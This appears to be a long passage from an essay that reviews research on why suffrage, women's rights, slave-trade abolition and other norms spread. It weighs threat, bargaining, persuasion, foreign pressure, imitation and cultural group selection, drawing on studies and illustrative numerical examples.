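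Their main measure used 16 major revolutionary events, including the revolutions of 1830, 1848 and 1917. Some versions gave more weight to events in countries that were closer or had a more similar language. In 12 western European countries, one extra revolution abroad was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75%, which would, for example, turn a 4% chance into about 7%.

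The effect was larger near the revolution, as one would expect if news of it changed people's estimate of the danger. It was smaller but still present when Aidt and Jensen added countries in southern and eastern Europe. But news from Paris in 1848 spread liberal ideas as well as fear, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Aidt and Jensen tried to do so by counting influential liberal writers from each country, living at home or in exile. Having more of these writers was not clearly associated with wider suffrage, and controlling for them left the effect of revolutions intact. Because a count of writers is a crude measure of what people believed, this result weakens the explanation that liberal ideas widened suffrage but does not rule it out.

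They found that income and education did little to explain how many men could vote, although richer countries were more likely to pass a reform in a given year. This is some evidence that prosperity alone was not enough to extend the vote.

The evidence on inequality is harder to interpret. Acemoglu and Robinson's original model implies that elites in unequal countries are more likely to concede the vote because they find it harder to buy off the poor. Aidt and Jensen found that elites in unequal countries responded less to revolutions abroad. They explain this by adding repression to the model, since elites with more to lose from democracy have more reason to fight it. This explanation is plausible, but the expanded model can fit either pattern, so finding one of them is only weak evidence for it.

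Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) uses worldwide data on voting rights since the first representative institutions, along with what the people involved said at the time. He concludes that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it. According to Aidt and Jensen, his statistical test covers only the period after the First World War and mostly measures simple correlations between reform and unrest such as riots and strikes. Such correlations are weaker evidence than the English study, because people may also protest more when they expect reform.

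For the bargain to work, the vote also has to make revolt less attractive. *Ballot or Bullet* (2022) compares British towns around the election of 1868, the first after the Second Reform Act gave many urban workers the vote. Social conflict fell more in towns where the Act had enfranchised more people. The study attributes this to both their new political influence and local economic growth, so the vote seems to have reduced conflict partly in the way the model predicts.

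### Other reasons to share power

Some elites may have gained from a wider vote even without a threat. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that enlarging the electorate encourages politicians to provide public goods, which benefit everybody, instead of buying support with favours.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government can spend 100 on favours or on clean water worth 12 to each person. With ten voters, a candidate can promise six of them about 16.7 each and beat a rival who offers water. With a hundred voters, he needs 51 and can promise each only about 2, so a rival who offers water wins. The original ten voters received an average of 10 each under the old system, and each now gets water worth 12. A voter who doesn't know whether he will be among the six should therefore prefer the larger electorate.

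Lizzeri and Persico apply the theory to nineteenth-century Britain, whose crowded cities badly needed sewers and clean water. The theory explains how a selfish elite could choose reform freely. But Acemoglu and Robinson cite historians who found that most members of Parliament in the 1860s were deeply suspicious of any extension of the vote, which is odd if most of the elite stood to benefit. The theory also doesn't explain why voters near the Swing riots changed their minds more than others.

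Competition between parties is another possible explanation. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli, who had just helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill, passed a more radical one. He may have hoped that grateful workers would vote for him, but the Act does not fit that motive well. It enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong. He lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and competed over its details.

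Some evidence on the 1867 bill also counts against the threat explanation. Aidt and Franck mention a study by Turner and Zhan, who found that London share prices reacted badly to the bill. If investors had thought it would prevent a revolution, prices should have risen. But they may have expected a milder reform to be enough to prevent one.

Military service also gave ordinary men leverage, because a state that needs millions of soldiers may have to offer them political rights in return. Ingesson and colleagues (2018) examine this idea in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, a worldwide study of conscription and voting rights since the Napoleonic Wars. Aidt and Jensen found some support for the idea in Europe, where war was associated with an increase of three to four percentage points in the share of men who could vote. But war did not reliably predict when reforms happened, and neutral Sweden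 conceded democratic reforms in 1918 after revolutions in Russia and Germany frightened its conservatives.

Soldiers gain leverage because rulers need them to fight, and rioters gain it because rulers fear unrest. In both accounts, rights depend on people's ability to help or harm their rulers, an ability they could lose in a future where machines do most of the work and fighting.

### Women's suffrage

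Votes for women are hard to explain as a response to threat. British suffragettes destroyed letter boxes, cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, and their leader Emmeline Pankhurst thought Parliament would respond to nothing else. But they could not have overthrown the state. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this and attribute women's suffrage in Britain, granted in stages in 1918 and 1928, mostly to changing social values. They add that giving women the vote had no major effect on redistribution between rich and poor, so the rich had less reason to resist. The claim about redistribution is questionable, because in several places public spending, especially on education and maternity care, rose after women gained the vote.

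The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele has a less idealistic explanation. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, divides the countries that enfranchised women into four groups:

- In 44%, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it.
- In 28%, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage, so domestic bargaining may explain little.
- In 15%, it came with a reform that gave the vote to all citizens.
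- The other 14% were mixed cases, often countries returning to democracy.

For the gradual group, she argues that politicians supported women's suffrage when they faced serious competition and believed that women would, on average, vote for their party. Przeworski similarly concludes from his worldwide data that once workers had the vote, the parties that organised them treated women's suffrage as a way to win elections.

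Politicians' expectations about how new voters would vote could also delay reform. In France between the world wars, many politicians of the anticlerical Radical party feared that women would vote as their priests advised, and the Senate repeatedly blocked women's suffrage. French women first voted in 1945. French arguments for equality were hardly weaker than those in countries that acted earlier, so differences in moral insight alone can't easily explain the delay.

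Teele thinks women's suffrage required activism as well as electoral interest, because suffrage movements showed politicians how women might vote and offered them an organisation that could bring women to the polls. Most activists presumably joined because they thought exclusion was wrong, so moral conviction may have created the movements even where politicians listened for selfish reasons, much as in the British campaign against slavery.

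Wars and revolutions could help women gain political representation even when women threatened no one. *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* describes how conflicts removed old elites and forced countries to rewrite their constitutions, which gave activists a chance to press their demands. In such cases, violence explains when the chance came, but activists still needed to have a demand ready and persuade the new rulers to accept it.

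Married women's legal rights are harder for the bargaining explanation to account for, because parliaments elected only by men granted many of those rights. In 1870 and 1882, for example, Parliament gave English wives more control over their earnings and property. Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?*, argue that men had mixed interests. A man gained power from his wife's lack of rights, but he also cared about his daughters, who would be subject to their husbands, and about his grandchildren's education, which would suffer if their mothers had little say.

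When schooling mattered little, men put their interests as husbands first. As industrial economies began to reward education, leaving mothers powerless did more harm, and more men came to favour a law that would bind every husband. They needed a law because giving rights only to their own wives would have done nothing for their daughters.

This theory explains how a group could gain rights without threatening anyone or offering votes. It depends on a change in the economy and on men caring about women in their own families, so it gives much less reason to expect strangers to gain rights. It is also hard to distinguish from moral persuasion. A father who sees what the law does to his daughter may conclude that it is unjust to all wives, and he would vote for the same bill as a father who thinks only of his family.

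### Ideas about who deserved the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson's main objection to the idea that moral persuasion won poorer men the vote is the timing. Educated people across Europe could read Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany democratised long after France and Britain began to. The dates match industrialisation and unrest more closely than they match the spread of books. This is a good argument that new ideas were not enough, but they may still have been necessary, and ideas can take decades to persuade people.

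The statistical studies are not designed to detect a slow change of opinion that affected everyone. Aidt and Franck compare English constituencies with one another, so their estimate of the effect of riots would not pick up an argument that won support equally in all of them. Aidt and Jensen remove changes common to all their countries in each two-year period because such changes could distort their results, but this would also remove a general European shift towards political equality. Both studies can therefore show that threats had an effect, but they do not show that changing values had little effect.

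Values may also have influenced how elites responded to threats. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, rulers extend the vote only if they would lose more from repression than from democracy. Some of the losses from repression are practical, such as the expense of paying troops. But rulers also lose more if they are ashamed to kill protesters or their soldiers refuse to, so a moral change could lead them to extend the vote even though fear was the immediate reason.

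Threat is least helpful in explaining who received the vote. *Redefining the Nation*, a paper on ideas of political community, criticises scholars who treat such ideas as mere by-products of other forces, and discusses the historian Keith McClelland's work on British working-class reformers. The Chartists, a mass movement of the 1830s and 1840s, had demanded the vote for all men. Later reformers settled for male householders, which McClelland links to a new ideal of the "respectable and independent" working man. This ideal gave some workers a claim to the vote but excluded women, as well as men who were too poor or unsettled to meet it.

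The Whigs had drawn a similar line in 1832, when they wanted to give the vote to the "respectable" part of society, meaning property owners. This suited their interests, and they may also have believed in the distinction. The labourers whose riots had helped elect the Whigs were excluded, and most farm workers did not get the vote until 1884.

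## How conquest, pressure and imitation between states spread reforms

Many governments extended rights when no group at home could force them to. By Teele's count, a conqueror or colonial power introduced women's suffrage in more than a quarter of the countries that have it. Other governments gave in to pressure from a stronger state, copied a rival that had beaten them, or wanted foreign approval. A norm can therefore spread to almost every country even if people in only a few came to believe in it on their own.

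### Four channels and their marks

| Channel | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| Force | The reform arrives with an army or a naval attack and resembles the conqueror's own law. It may lapse when the troops leave. |
| Pressure through treaties, trade or aid | The reform follows a threat or an offer. Governments do the minimum, and strong states refuse. |
| Imitation of successful rivals | The reform follows a defeat or a rival's rise, though nobody abroad demands it. Rulers start with whatever they think won the war. |
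| Imitation for standing | Governments change what foreigners can easily see, often with little demand at home and weak enforcement. |

Arguments can also spread between states, and they may persuade people while conquest, pressure or imitation is spreading a reform. If people were persuaded, we would expect officials to enforce the new law even when they have something to lose by it and nobody abroad is watching, and to keep it after the pressure stops.

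Reforms often have mixed causes. The finance minister behind Denmark's 1792 decree against slave trading was a reformer, but also the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. The Danish trade was small, and its forts in Africa were expensive. He and his colleagues also expected Britain and France to abolish their own trades and then press smaller countries to do the same, so the prospect of foreign pressure influenced Denmark before anyone applied it.

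### Britain's campaign against other countries' slave trades

When Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, abolitionists expected other countries to follow. Most agreed in principle over the next twenty years, but the trade continued almost as before. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that ships carried an average of 525,000 captives across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850.

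British warships had no right to stop foreign merchant ships in peacetime, so to suppress the slave trade Britain pressed other states for treaties that let each navy search the other's merchant ships and that set up joint courts to judge the ones they seized. It also wanted the courts to condemn ships that were plainly fitted out for slaves but had none on board. As long as one country refused, slave traders could sail under its flag, and they often chose the American one.

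Where treaties failed, Britain used force against states too weak to resist. In 1839 Parliament told the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and in September Brazil passed a law against the slave trade. But when the United States objected to British searches in 1841 and 1858, Britain backed down. The Americans agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, after the slaveholding South had left the Union. How quickly a state complied depended heavily on how well it could resist, as we would expect if states complied mainly because of force and pressure.

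Britain's naval patrols did less to reduce the slave trade than its pressure on other governments. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols used over 14% of the navy's fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The large fall came when Brazil closed its market. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's direct efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, and most of that reduction must have come from coercing the countries that bought slaves.

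Pressure could also backfire. France agreed to mutual searches of ships in 1831, but British seizures angered the French so much that Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension in 1845. French abolitionists had to distance themselves from British ideas, and France freed its slaves only after its own revolution in 1848. In 1840 Britain sent a committed abolitionist to Havana as consul. After a slave revolt in 1844, the Cuban authorities cracked down on free Black people, and an 1845 law forbade officials to search plantations for illegally imported slaves.

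Brazil stopped importing slaves in the 1850s but kept slavery itself until 1888. It had given up the part that British warships could end by force, so its 1850 law against the trade is weak evidence of what Brazilians thought about slavery.

### What the campaign cost and why Britain paid for it

Kaufmann and Pape's estimate of the cost, nearly 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, is the usual evidence that Britain acted against its own interests. They break it down as follows:

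| Source of loss, 1808 to 1867 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05% |

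These items add up to 1.95%, while the published total is 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the goods sold to slave traders.

Nearly all of the estimated loss came from trade that Britain gave up and from freeing its own slaves, so the estimate is mainly evidence of what Britain would give up to end its own part in slavery. Acting against other countries cost only 0.05% of national income, less than the average of 0.23% that rich countries gave in untied development aid in the late twentieth century. But about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly of disease, and quarrels over the searches led to war scares with the United States and Spain and damaged relations with France.

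Self-interest doesn't explain Britain's campaign against the slave trade well. Depriving Cuba and Brazil of slaves would have helped British planters compete, but by the late 1830s the planters had lost their political influence, and most other people in Britain would have paid more for sugar. The naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the main trade routes. When 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, they said they expected to lose exports to Africa.

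Kaufmann and Pape explain the government's persistence as a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite issues. Here a ruling party accepted the abolitionists' programme but got few votes on other issues in return, because the abolitionists agreed about little except slavery. The party gained moral credit and avoided offending a crucial group of voters. Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, made up about 21% of the electorate after 1832, while the gap between the main parties was only 4 to 16 percentage points of the vote between 1835 and 1857. People who disliked the campaign rarely organised against it. The Whig government fell in 1841 after 33 of its own MPs deserted it over a proposal to lower duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves.

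The government acted partly out of electoral interest, but only because many voters cared about people who could do nothing for them. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that those voters were willing to pay because they believed in universal human equality. They think Dissenters saw slavery, along with the aristocracy and the established Church, as part of a national corruption for which God would punish England.

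Kaufmann and Pape accept that by the mid-eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery wrong because it violated a right to liberty that all men shared. Religion and domestic politics later made them willing to make sacrifices for that belief. This account weakens the case for truth-tracking less than it may seem to, because people would hardly expect God to punish them for slavery unless they already thought it wrong. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that a single case cannot show whether other costly moral campaigns need the same combination.

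The campaign also set a dangerous precedent. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) traces how the treaties helped establish slavery as a "crime against humanity" and spread the idea that states could enforce humanitarian norms by force. European powers later used that idea to justify conquest. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his rule in the Congo as a fight against slave traders, and his officials then forced the population to gather rubber. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* criticizes the campaign as a model and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

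### Reform after defeat

Defeat gives rulers a reason to copy whoever beat them. The results usually include some reforms that make people's lives better and others that mainly make the state stronger:

| State | Improved people's lives | Mainly strengthened the state |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia after 1806 | End of hereditary serfdom, less flogging of soldiers, citizenship for Jews | Conscription, a better general staff |
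| Russia after the Crimean War | End of serfdom, public trials with juries, shorter military service | Conscription of all classes, a large army reserve |
| Japan after 1868 | Elementary schools, an end to judicial torture and to legal outcast status | Conscription, a new land tax, a national police force |
| West Germany after 1945 | Free elections, constitutional rights, no death penalty | Rearmament, from 1955 |
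| Japan after 1945 | Votes for women, land for tenant farmers, legal trade unions | Little at first, since the occupiers disbanded the army |

After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, reformers argued that French soldiers fought well because they had a stake in their country. The government ended hereditary serfdom, but many peasants had to hand over a third or half of their land to become full owners of the rest. The king also promised a constitution. The promise lapsed once Napoleon was gone, as we would expect if rivalry had driven the reforms, and Prussia got its constitution only after the revolution of 1848.

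Serfdom made it hard for Russia to build a modern army. A serf became legally free when the army took him, and he then served for up to 25 years. Training large numbers of men for a few years and sending them home as reservists would therefore have ended serfdom village by village. Tsar Alexander II also had a motive besides military need. In 1856 he warned the Moscow nobility that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. The state made the freed peasants pay for their land for more than forty years.

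American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s without conquering it. The treaties that followed exempted Westerners from Japanese courts, and Western governments would not give up this privilege until Japan had laws they considered civilised. Japan rewrote its criminal law with the help of a French jurist, and the foreign courts in Japan closed in 1899. Japan's leaders were both copying rivals and seeking standing, and not everything they copied was humane. The civil code of 1898 put wives under the authority of the male head of the household, and Japan acquired colonies of its own, first Taiwan and later Korea.

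The reforms after 1945 went further because the occupiers could overrule the old elite. Sasaoka (2023), in *女性参政権成立の計量分析*, a quantitative study of women's suffrage, notes that Japan's upper house had kept rejecting votes for women. After the defeat, women voted in the 1946 election. Japan has never amended the constitution that American officials drafted, although the occupation ended in 1952. People who gained land or the vote had good reason to defend the new order, so a reform imposed by force can win support later.

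In West Germany too, institutions changed before many people's beliefs did. American surveys in the first years of the occupation found that about half of the Germans questioned thought Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. The occupiers also left in place laws they did not object to, including the Nazi version of the law against sex between men, which West Germany kept until 1969.

### How votes for women spread

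The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe the spread of an international norm in three stages:

1. **Emergence.** Campaigners persuade a few governments, usually against strong resistance. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant, for example, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for the rules that protect them and their medics.
2. **Cascade.** Once roughly a third of states have adopted the norm, others follow quickly. Their leaders want legitimacy, wish to belong, or care what other leaders think of them.
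3. **Internalisation.** People take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

A norm can stall at any point, and the model doesn't explain why the tipping point should be about a third.

Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. After the 1848 women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, it took until 1930 for 20 countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The pioneers included New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of which was a great power.

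*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) examines what predicted when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. For each year, it considers only the countries that had not yet done so. Before 1930, countries were more likely to act if they were Western, had a national women's organisation, or became independent at around that time. After 1930, recent independence still mattered, but adoption depended more on how many other countries had acted, both in the region and worldwide, and on links to the international suffrage movement.

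Paxton, Hughes and Green (2006), in *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003*, also found that adoption became more likely as the international movement grew. Of the factors in Sasaoka's data for 1900 to 1950, including income, only the share of a country's region that had already acted clearly predicted reform. An increase of ten percentage points in that share raised the odds of reform the next year by an estimated 37%, with a plausible range of 3% to 83%.

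Neighbouring states may also adopt a reform at about the same time because the same events affected them all. Many African countries gave women the vote in the 1950s and 1960s because they were all leaving European empires and writing constitutions. Imitation also has limits. Women in all of Switzerland's larger neighbours could vote by 1946, but Swiss men rejected the change in a 1959 referendum and accepted it only in 1971. Castillo argues in *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women's Suffrage in Latin America* that reform in early Latin American cases required politicians both to expect an electoral benefit and to be comfortable with how it would change relations between men and women.

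If the stages are right, the early adopters are the best evidence about persuasion, because campaigners there had to persuade people in their own country. Countries that joined during the cascade add much less evidence.

### Reforms for a foreign audience

By 2020, according to the Pew Research Center, none of 198 countries and territories barred women from voting because of their sex, though a few held no national elections. A ruler who faces no real electoral competition can easily let women vote, and doing so may please foreigners.

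*Compliance or Camouflage?* (Donno, Fox and Kaasik, 2018) argues that some dictators adopt women's rights laws to please foreign governments and organisations that promote democracy. Those governments and organisations reward progress on both elections and women's rights, so a ruler who will not risk a fair election can pass equality laws instead. The paper supports this argument with data on such laws in 90 countries from 1996 to 2015.

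Foreign audiences do seem to respond when autocracies adopt reforms for women. In *International Rewards for Gender Equality Reforms in Autocracies*, Bush, Donno and Zetterberg (2024) gave professionals in development and democracy promotion descriptions of imaginary autocracies whose features varied, and found that reforms for women improved a country's reputation. Bush and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that found a similar effect among ordinary Swedes and Americans.

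It is less clear how much rulers change in return. *Appointment of Women to Authoritarian Cabinets in Africa* links a 250% increase in aid from democracies to only a 1.8% increase in women's share of cabinet seats, and only in later years. It finds no sign that rulers appoint more women to make up for becoming more autocratic. A law passed for show can still help the women it covers, but it is poor evidence that the ruler's values have improved.

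### Democracy, fascism and communism

If states copy whoever is winning, the kind of government that spreads should depend on which states win. Gunitsky (2014), in *From Shocks to Waves*, tested this for the twentieth century and found that sudden shifts of power among the leading states helped to produce waves of democracy, fascism and communism, after allowing for domestic conditions and neighbours' influence. The result for democracy mostly holds whether he measures power by economic output or by a broader index of national strength.

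Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) discuss the book in which he developed the theory. Rising powers spread their systems by coercion, as when the Soviet Union imposed communism on Eastern Europe, and by inducement, as when the United States offered Marshall Plan aid to Western Europe. Other states copied them without coercion or inducement. In the 1930s people blamed the Depression on the American system and admired Germany's rapid recovery, so fascism gained prestige abroad even though Germany never became as powerful as the United States.

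David Edelstein, one of the reviewers, points out that domestic changes may also cause international ones. Changes inside the Soviet Union helped cause its collapse, which then set off democratic reforms elsewhere.

Such waves tend to reverse. After 1918 new democracies appeared all over Europe, and most had failed by 1939. In an extract from his book on the blog Page 99 Test (2017), Gunitsky argues that failure is "baked" into democratic waves, because a shock pushes countries to adopt democracy despite little domestic support, and that pressure soon fades. *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018) identifies thirteen waves over more than two centuries and concludes that no history of democracy can treat countries in isolation. A wave of new democracies therefore partly reflects which states were strong at the time.

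### How illiberal laws spread

Colonial powers spread repressive laws as well as reforms. The British banned "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" in the Indian Penal Code of 1860 and introduced similar laws in colonies from Nigeria to Singapore. England and Wales legalised sex between men in 1967, but many former colonies kept the ban, and some of their politicians now defend it as a local tradition. India's Supreme Court did not lift the ban for consenting adults until 2018.

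Governments today voluntarily copy repressive laws from one another. In 2012 Russia required groups that received foreign money and engaged in broadly defined "political activity" to register as foreign agents. Hungary passed a milder law on foreign-funded groups in 2017, and Kyrgyzstan and Georgia adopted their own versions in 2024. Georgia's government defended its policy by citing an American law of 1938, and in 2025 it passed a new act that it presented as a copy of that law. A government can thus use a democracy's reputation to justify restricting its critics. Surveillance technology spreads even more easily, because companies in China, the United States and Israel sell it to governments of every kind.

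### When democratic powers weaken

If many liberal laws depend on outside pressure and concern for international standing, they should weaken as democratic powers lose strength or interest. V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, and in 2025 the country closed its main aid agency, which had funded many groups that promote elections and women's rights. *Hegemonic shocks and patterns of secession* (Suh, Griffiths and Gunitsky, 2025) reports that the rise and fall of great powers sets off waves of independence movements, partly by weakening central governments for a time. This is evidence that such shifts in power can change domestic politics far away, though secession is not itself a moral improvement or decline.

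Some liberal norms may depend less on great powers. The political scientist Margarita Petrova studied the bans on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. She argues that this opposition helped the campaigns. But in 2025 five democracies that border Russia (Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) decided to leave the landmine treaty, more because they feared an invasion than because of any loss of foreign approval.

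Burkina Faso is closer to a case where Western pressure was lifted. Its military rulers expelled French troops in 2023 and turned to Russia, and in 2025 its appointed parliament made homosexuality a crime for the first time. Public opinion was already hostile to gay people, so Western influence may have been holding back a law that many citizens wanted. A better test would compare countries that lost the same amount of Western aid or protection but differ in how far their own citizens had fought for the rights at stake. If laws protecting those rights survive mainly where there was a strong domestic movement, persuasion at home did more to secure them than pressure from abroad.

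## Models in which values spread because they help groups succeed

Rivalry between states is one case of cultural group selection, in which norms spread because they help groups compete with one another. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson helped develop the theory of this process. If modern values spread this way, they must have been useful to the societies that held them, but they need not be correct.

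### How the process works

Group selection can act on norms only if norms differ between groups, persist within each group and affect how well the group does. Genes seldom differ enough between neighbouring groups, because migration keeps mixing the groups' genes. Norms differ more, because a migrant's children usually grow up with the local customs. In 2009 Bell, Richerson and McElreath compared survey answers about values with genetic data and found that neighbouring groups differed about ten times as much in culture as in genes.

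Norms persist partly because people copy the majority and punish anyone who deviates. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can keep almost any behaviour in place if the penalty outweighs the gain from deviating. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, quotes their comment on a behaviour that everybody enforces: "It is irrelevant whether *X* benefits the group or is socially destructive." An experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter supports this. People in 16 societies played a game in which they contributed to a common fund and could punish one another. In some places, players punished those who gave generously as well as those who gave little, and cooperation stayed low.

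A norm that helps a group can spread because the group grows faster or defeats its neighbours, because other groups copy it, or because people move to the group for a better life. Norms spread slowly through war and extinction. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of how often groups died out in Papua New Guinea to estimate that a helpful norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups this way. Slavery lost its legal standing almost everywhere in about two centuries, so if selection explains that change, it must have worked mostly through imitation and pressure.

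### A toy example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two societies have 1,000 members each. In the first, 80% of people hold a cooperative norm, and in the second, 20% do. People who hold the norm leave 5% fewer successors each than their neighbours who don't, perhaps because they spend time on shared defence. But the norm helps the whole society, which grows by half the percentage of members who hold it, so the first society grows by 40% and the second by 10%.

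The share of holders falls slightly in both societies, from 80% to 79.2% in the cooperative society and from 20% to 19.2% in the other. But the cooperative society now has 1,400 members and the other has 1,100. Together they have about 1,319 holders among 2,500 people, so the overall share has risen from 50% to 52.8%.

This result depends on how much the norm helps the group and on how different the societies are:

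| Starting shares of holders | Growth of each society | Overall share after one period |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | Half its share of holders | 52.8% |
| 80% and 20% | A twentieth of its share of holders | 49.6% |
| 55% and 45% | Half its share of holders | 48.8% |

Even in the favourable case, the norm spreads only temporarily. If the process repeats, the overall share of holders peaks at about 66% after ten periods and falls back to 50% after about 27. By then nearly everyone lives in the more cooperative society, where the share of holders has been falling from the start. This is why the theory needs something like punishment. If that society punished norm-breakers enough to cancel the holders' 5% disadvantage, its share of holders would stay at 80%, and the overall share would rise towards 80%.

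The calculation does not depend on whether the norm is right. The numbers would be the same whether the norm was to nurse the sick or to raid a weaker people and divide the plunder fairly.

### Blind selection or deliberate design

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) tested the theory among four herding peoples in Kenya. They asked 759 people from nine clans about their norms and their willingness to cooperate with members of other groups. People were more willing to cooperate with members of groups whose norms resembled their own. The theory predicts this, because competition between culturally different groups should favour cooperation among people who share norms. But people may also find it easier to trust someone whose behaviour they can predict, which would produce the same pattern without selection between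 groups.

Smith accepts that cultural groups compete, and that larger and better-organised ones have often displaced others, but he doubts that people follow norms as blindly as many of the models assume. In economic games, people tend to copy whoever earns the most, which often reduces cooperation because the top earners are the most selfish. They also punish cheats more selectively than the theory predicts, mainly when it is likely to bring them better treatment later.

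People also redesign norms that are not working. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, were exhausting their waters. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on taking turns at the best fishing spots, which made cheating easy to detect. They did not copy a more successful village, and no rival village forced them to change.

If Smith is right, many norms improve because people want better ones and can negotiate them, which is faster than waiting for badly run groups to fail. But this doesn't guarantee moral improvement, because people who design norms for their own benefit have little reason to consider anyone absent from the negotiation. The bargaining explanation has the same weakness.

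### Monogamous marriage

About 85% of the societies that anthropologists have recorded let a man have several wives (polygyny). Rich and powerful men gain most from polygyny and usually have the most influence over the law, yet most highly developed countries forbid it. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) argue that monogamy spread because it helped societies compete.

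Henrich and colleagues illustrate the idea with 20 men and 20 women. The 12 men of highest status each marry one woman. The top five then take a second wife, the top two a third, and the top man a fourth. All the women are now married, and most husbands have only one wife, but eight men (40%) have no wife. Henrich and colleagues expect the unmarried men to take more risks and commit more crimes. They also expect married men to devote fewer resources to their children when they can use those resources to find another wife.

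There is good evidence that marriage and crime are connected. One study followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school until they were 70 and found that they were 35% less likely to commit a crime while they were married. In China, a rise of 0.01 in the number of men per woman went with a 3% rise in property and violent crime. Provinces had introduced the one-child policy at different times for reasons unrelated to crime, which makes it more likely that the shortage of women caused the increase.

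These studies are about unmarried men, not polygyny. To connect the two, Henrich and colleagues rely partly on comparisons between countries, which they admit are crude. They estimate from these comparisons that the share of men who are unmarried is 13 to 27 percentage points higher in a country where polygyny is widespread than in one where it is negligible.

Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, tested this link with 84 million records from 74 censuses in 30 countries. Within each country, areas with more polygyny had more unmarried men in their twenties in only 6 censuses, and fewer in 34. One reason is that a growing population where men marry younger women has more potential brides than grooms, whereas the example of 20 men and 20 women assumes equal numbers. If there are 50 women for 40 men, 10 men can marry two wives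 each and the other 30 can marry one each.

In *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, the economist Jingyuan Deng (2026) replied using a different measure, the number of married women per married man, because a census often misses polygyny when wives of the same man live in separate dwellings. By this measure, polygyny is associated with more unmarried men aged 15 to 29, but the difference almost disappears by the time men reach their forties. If Deng is right, polygyny delays marriage for young men but doesn't leave many of them single for life. Polygyny could still raise crime, since young men commit much of it, but the effect would be smaller than the original example suggests.

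Even if monogamy has every benefit that Henrich and colleagues describe, it may have spread for other reasons. They concentrate on its effects and say little about its history. Japan banned polygyny in 1880 and Nepal in 1963, when both were copying Western institutions, and they might have copied Western marriage law even if it didn't benefit them. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, which uses data from 29 populations, offers an explanation that doesn't involve competition between groups. In unequal farming societies, few men were rich enough to support several wives, and the very rich gained less from each additional wife. This is a better explanation of why most marriages were monogamous than of why governments made monogamy compulsory.

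Henrich and colleagues also accept that competition between groups can favour polygyny. Groups that live by raiding may benefit from having unmarried young men who are eager for plunder and captives. So the process that they believe spread monogamy among trading states with standing armies could spread polygyny elsewhere.

### War and the growth of states

The same theory may help explain why people live in states of millions rather than villages. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) presents a computer model of Africa and Eurasia covering 3,000 years. The model divides the map into squares, each holding a community, and some communities have institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate. These institutions are burdensome, so communities tend to lose them unless war makes them worth keeping. Neighbours fight, larger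 and better-organised states usually win, and winners may impose their institutions on the losers. Horse-based military technology spreads from the Eurasian steppe and makes wars more intense.

The model accounted for two-thirds of the variation in where large states arose, according to *Can math explain history*, a summary on Turchin's website. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16%. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) later tested rival hypotheses statistically in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution* and found that large societies were more likely where farming had a long history and the steppe was near.

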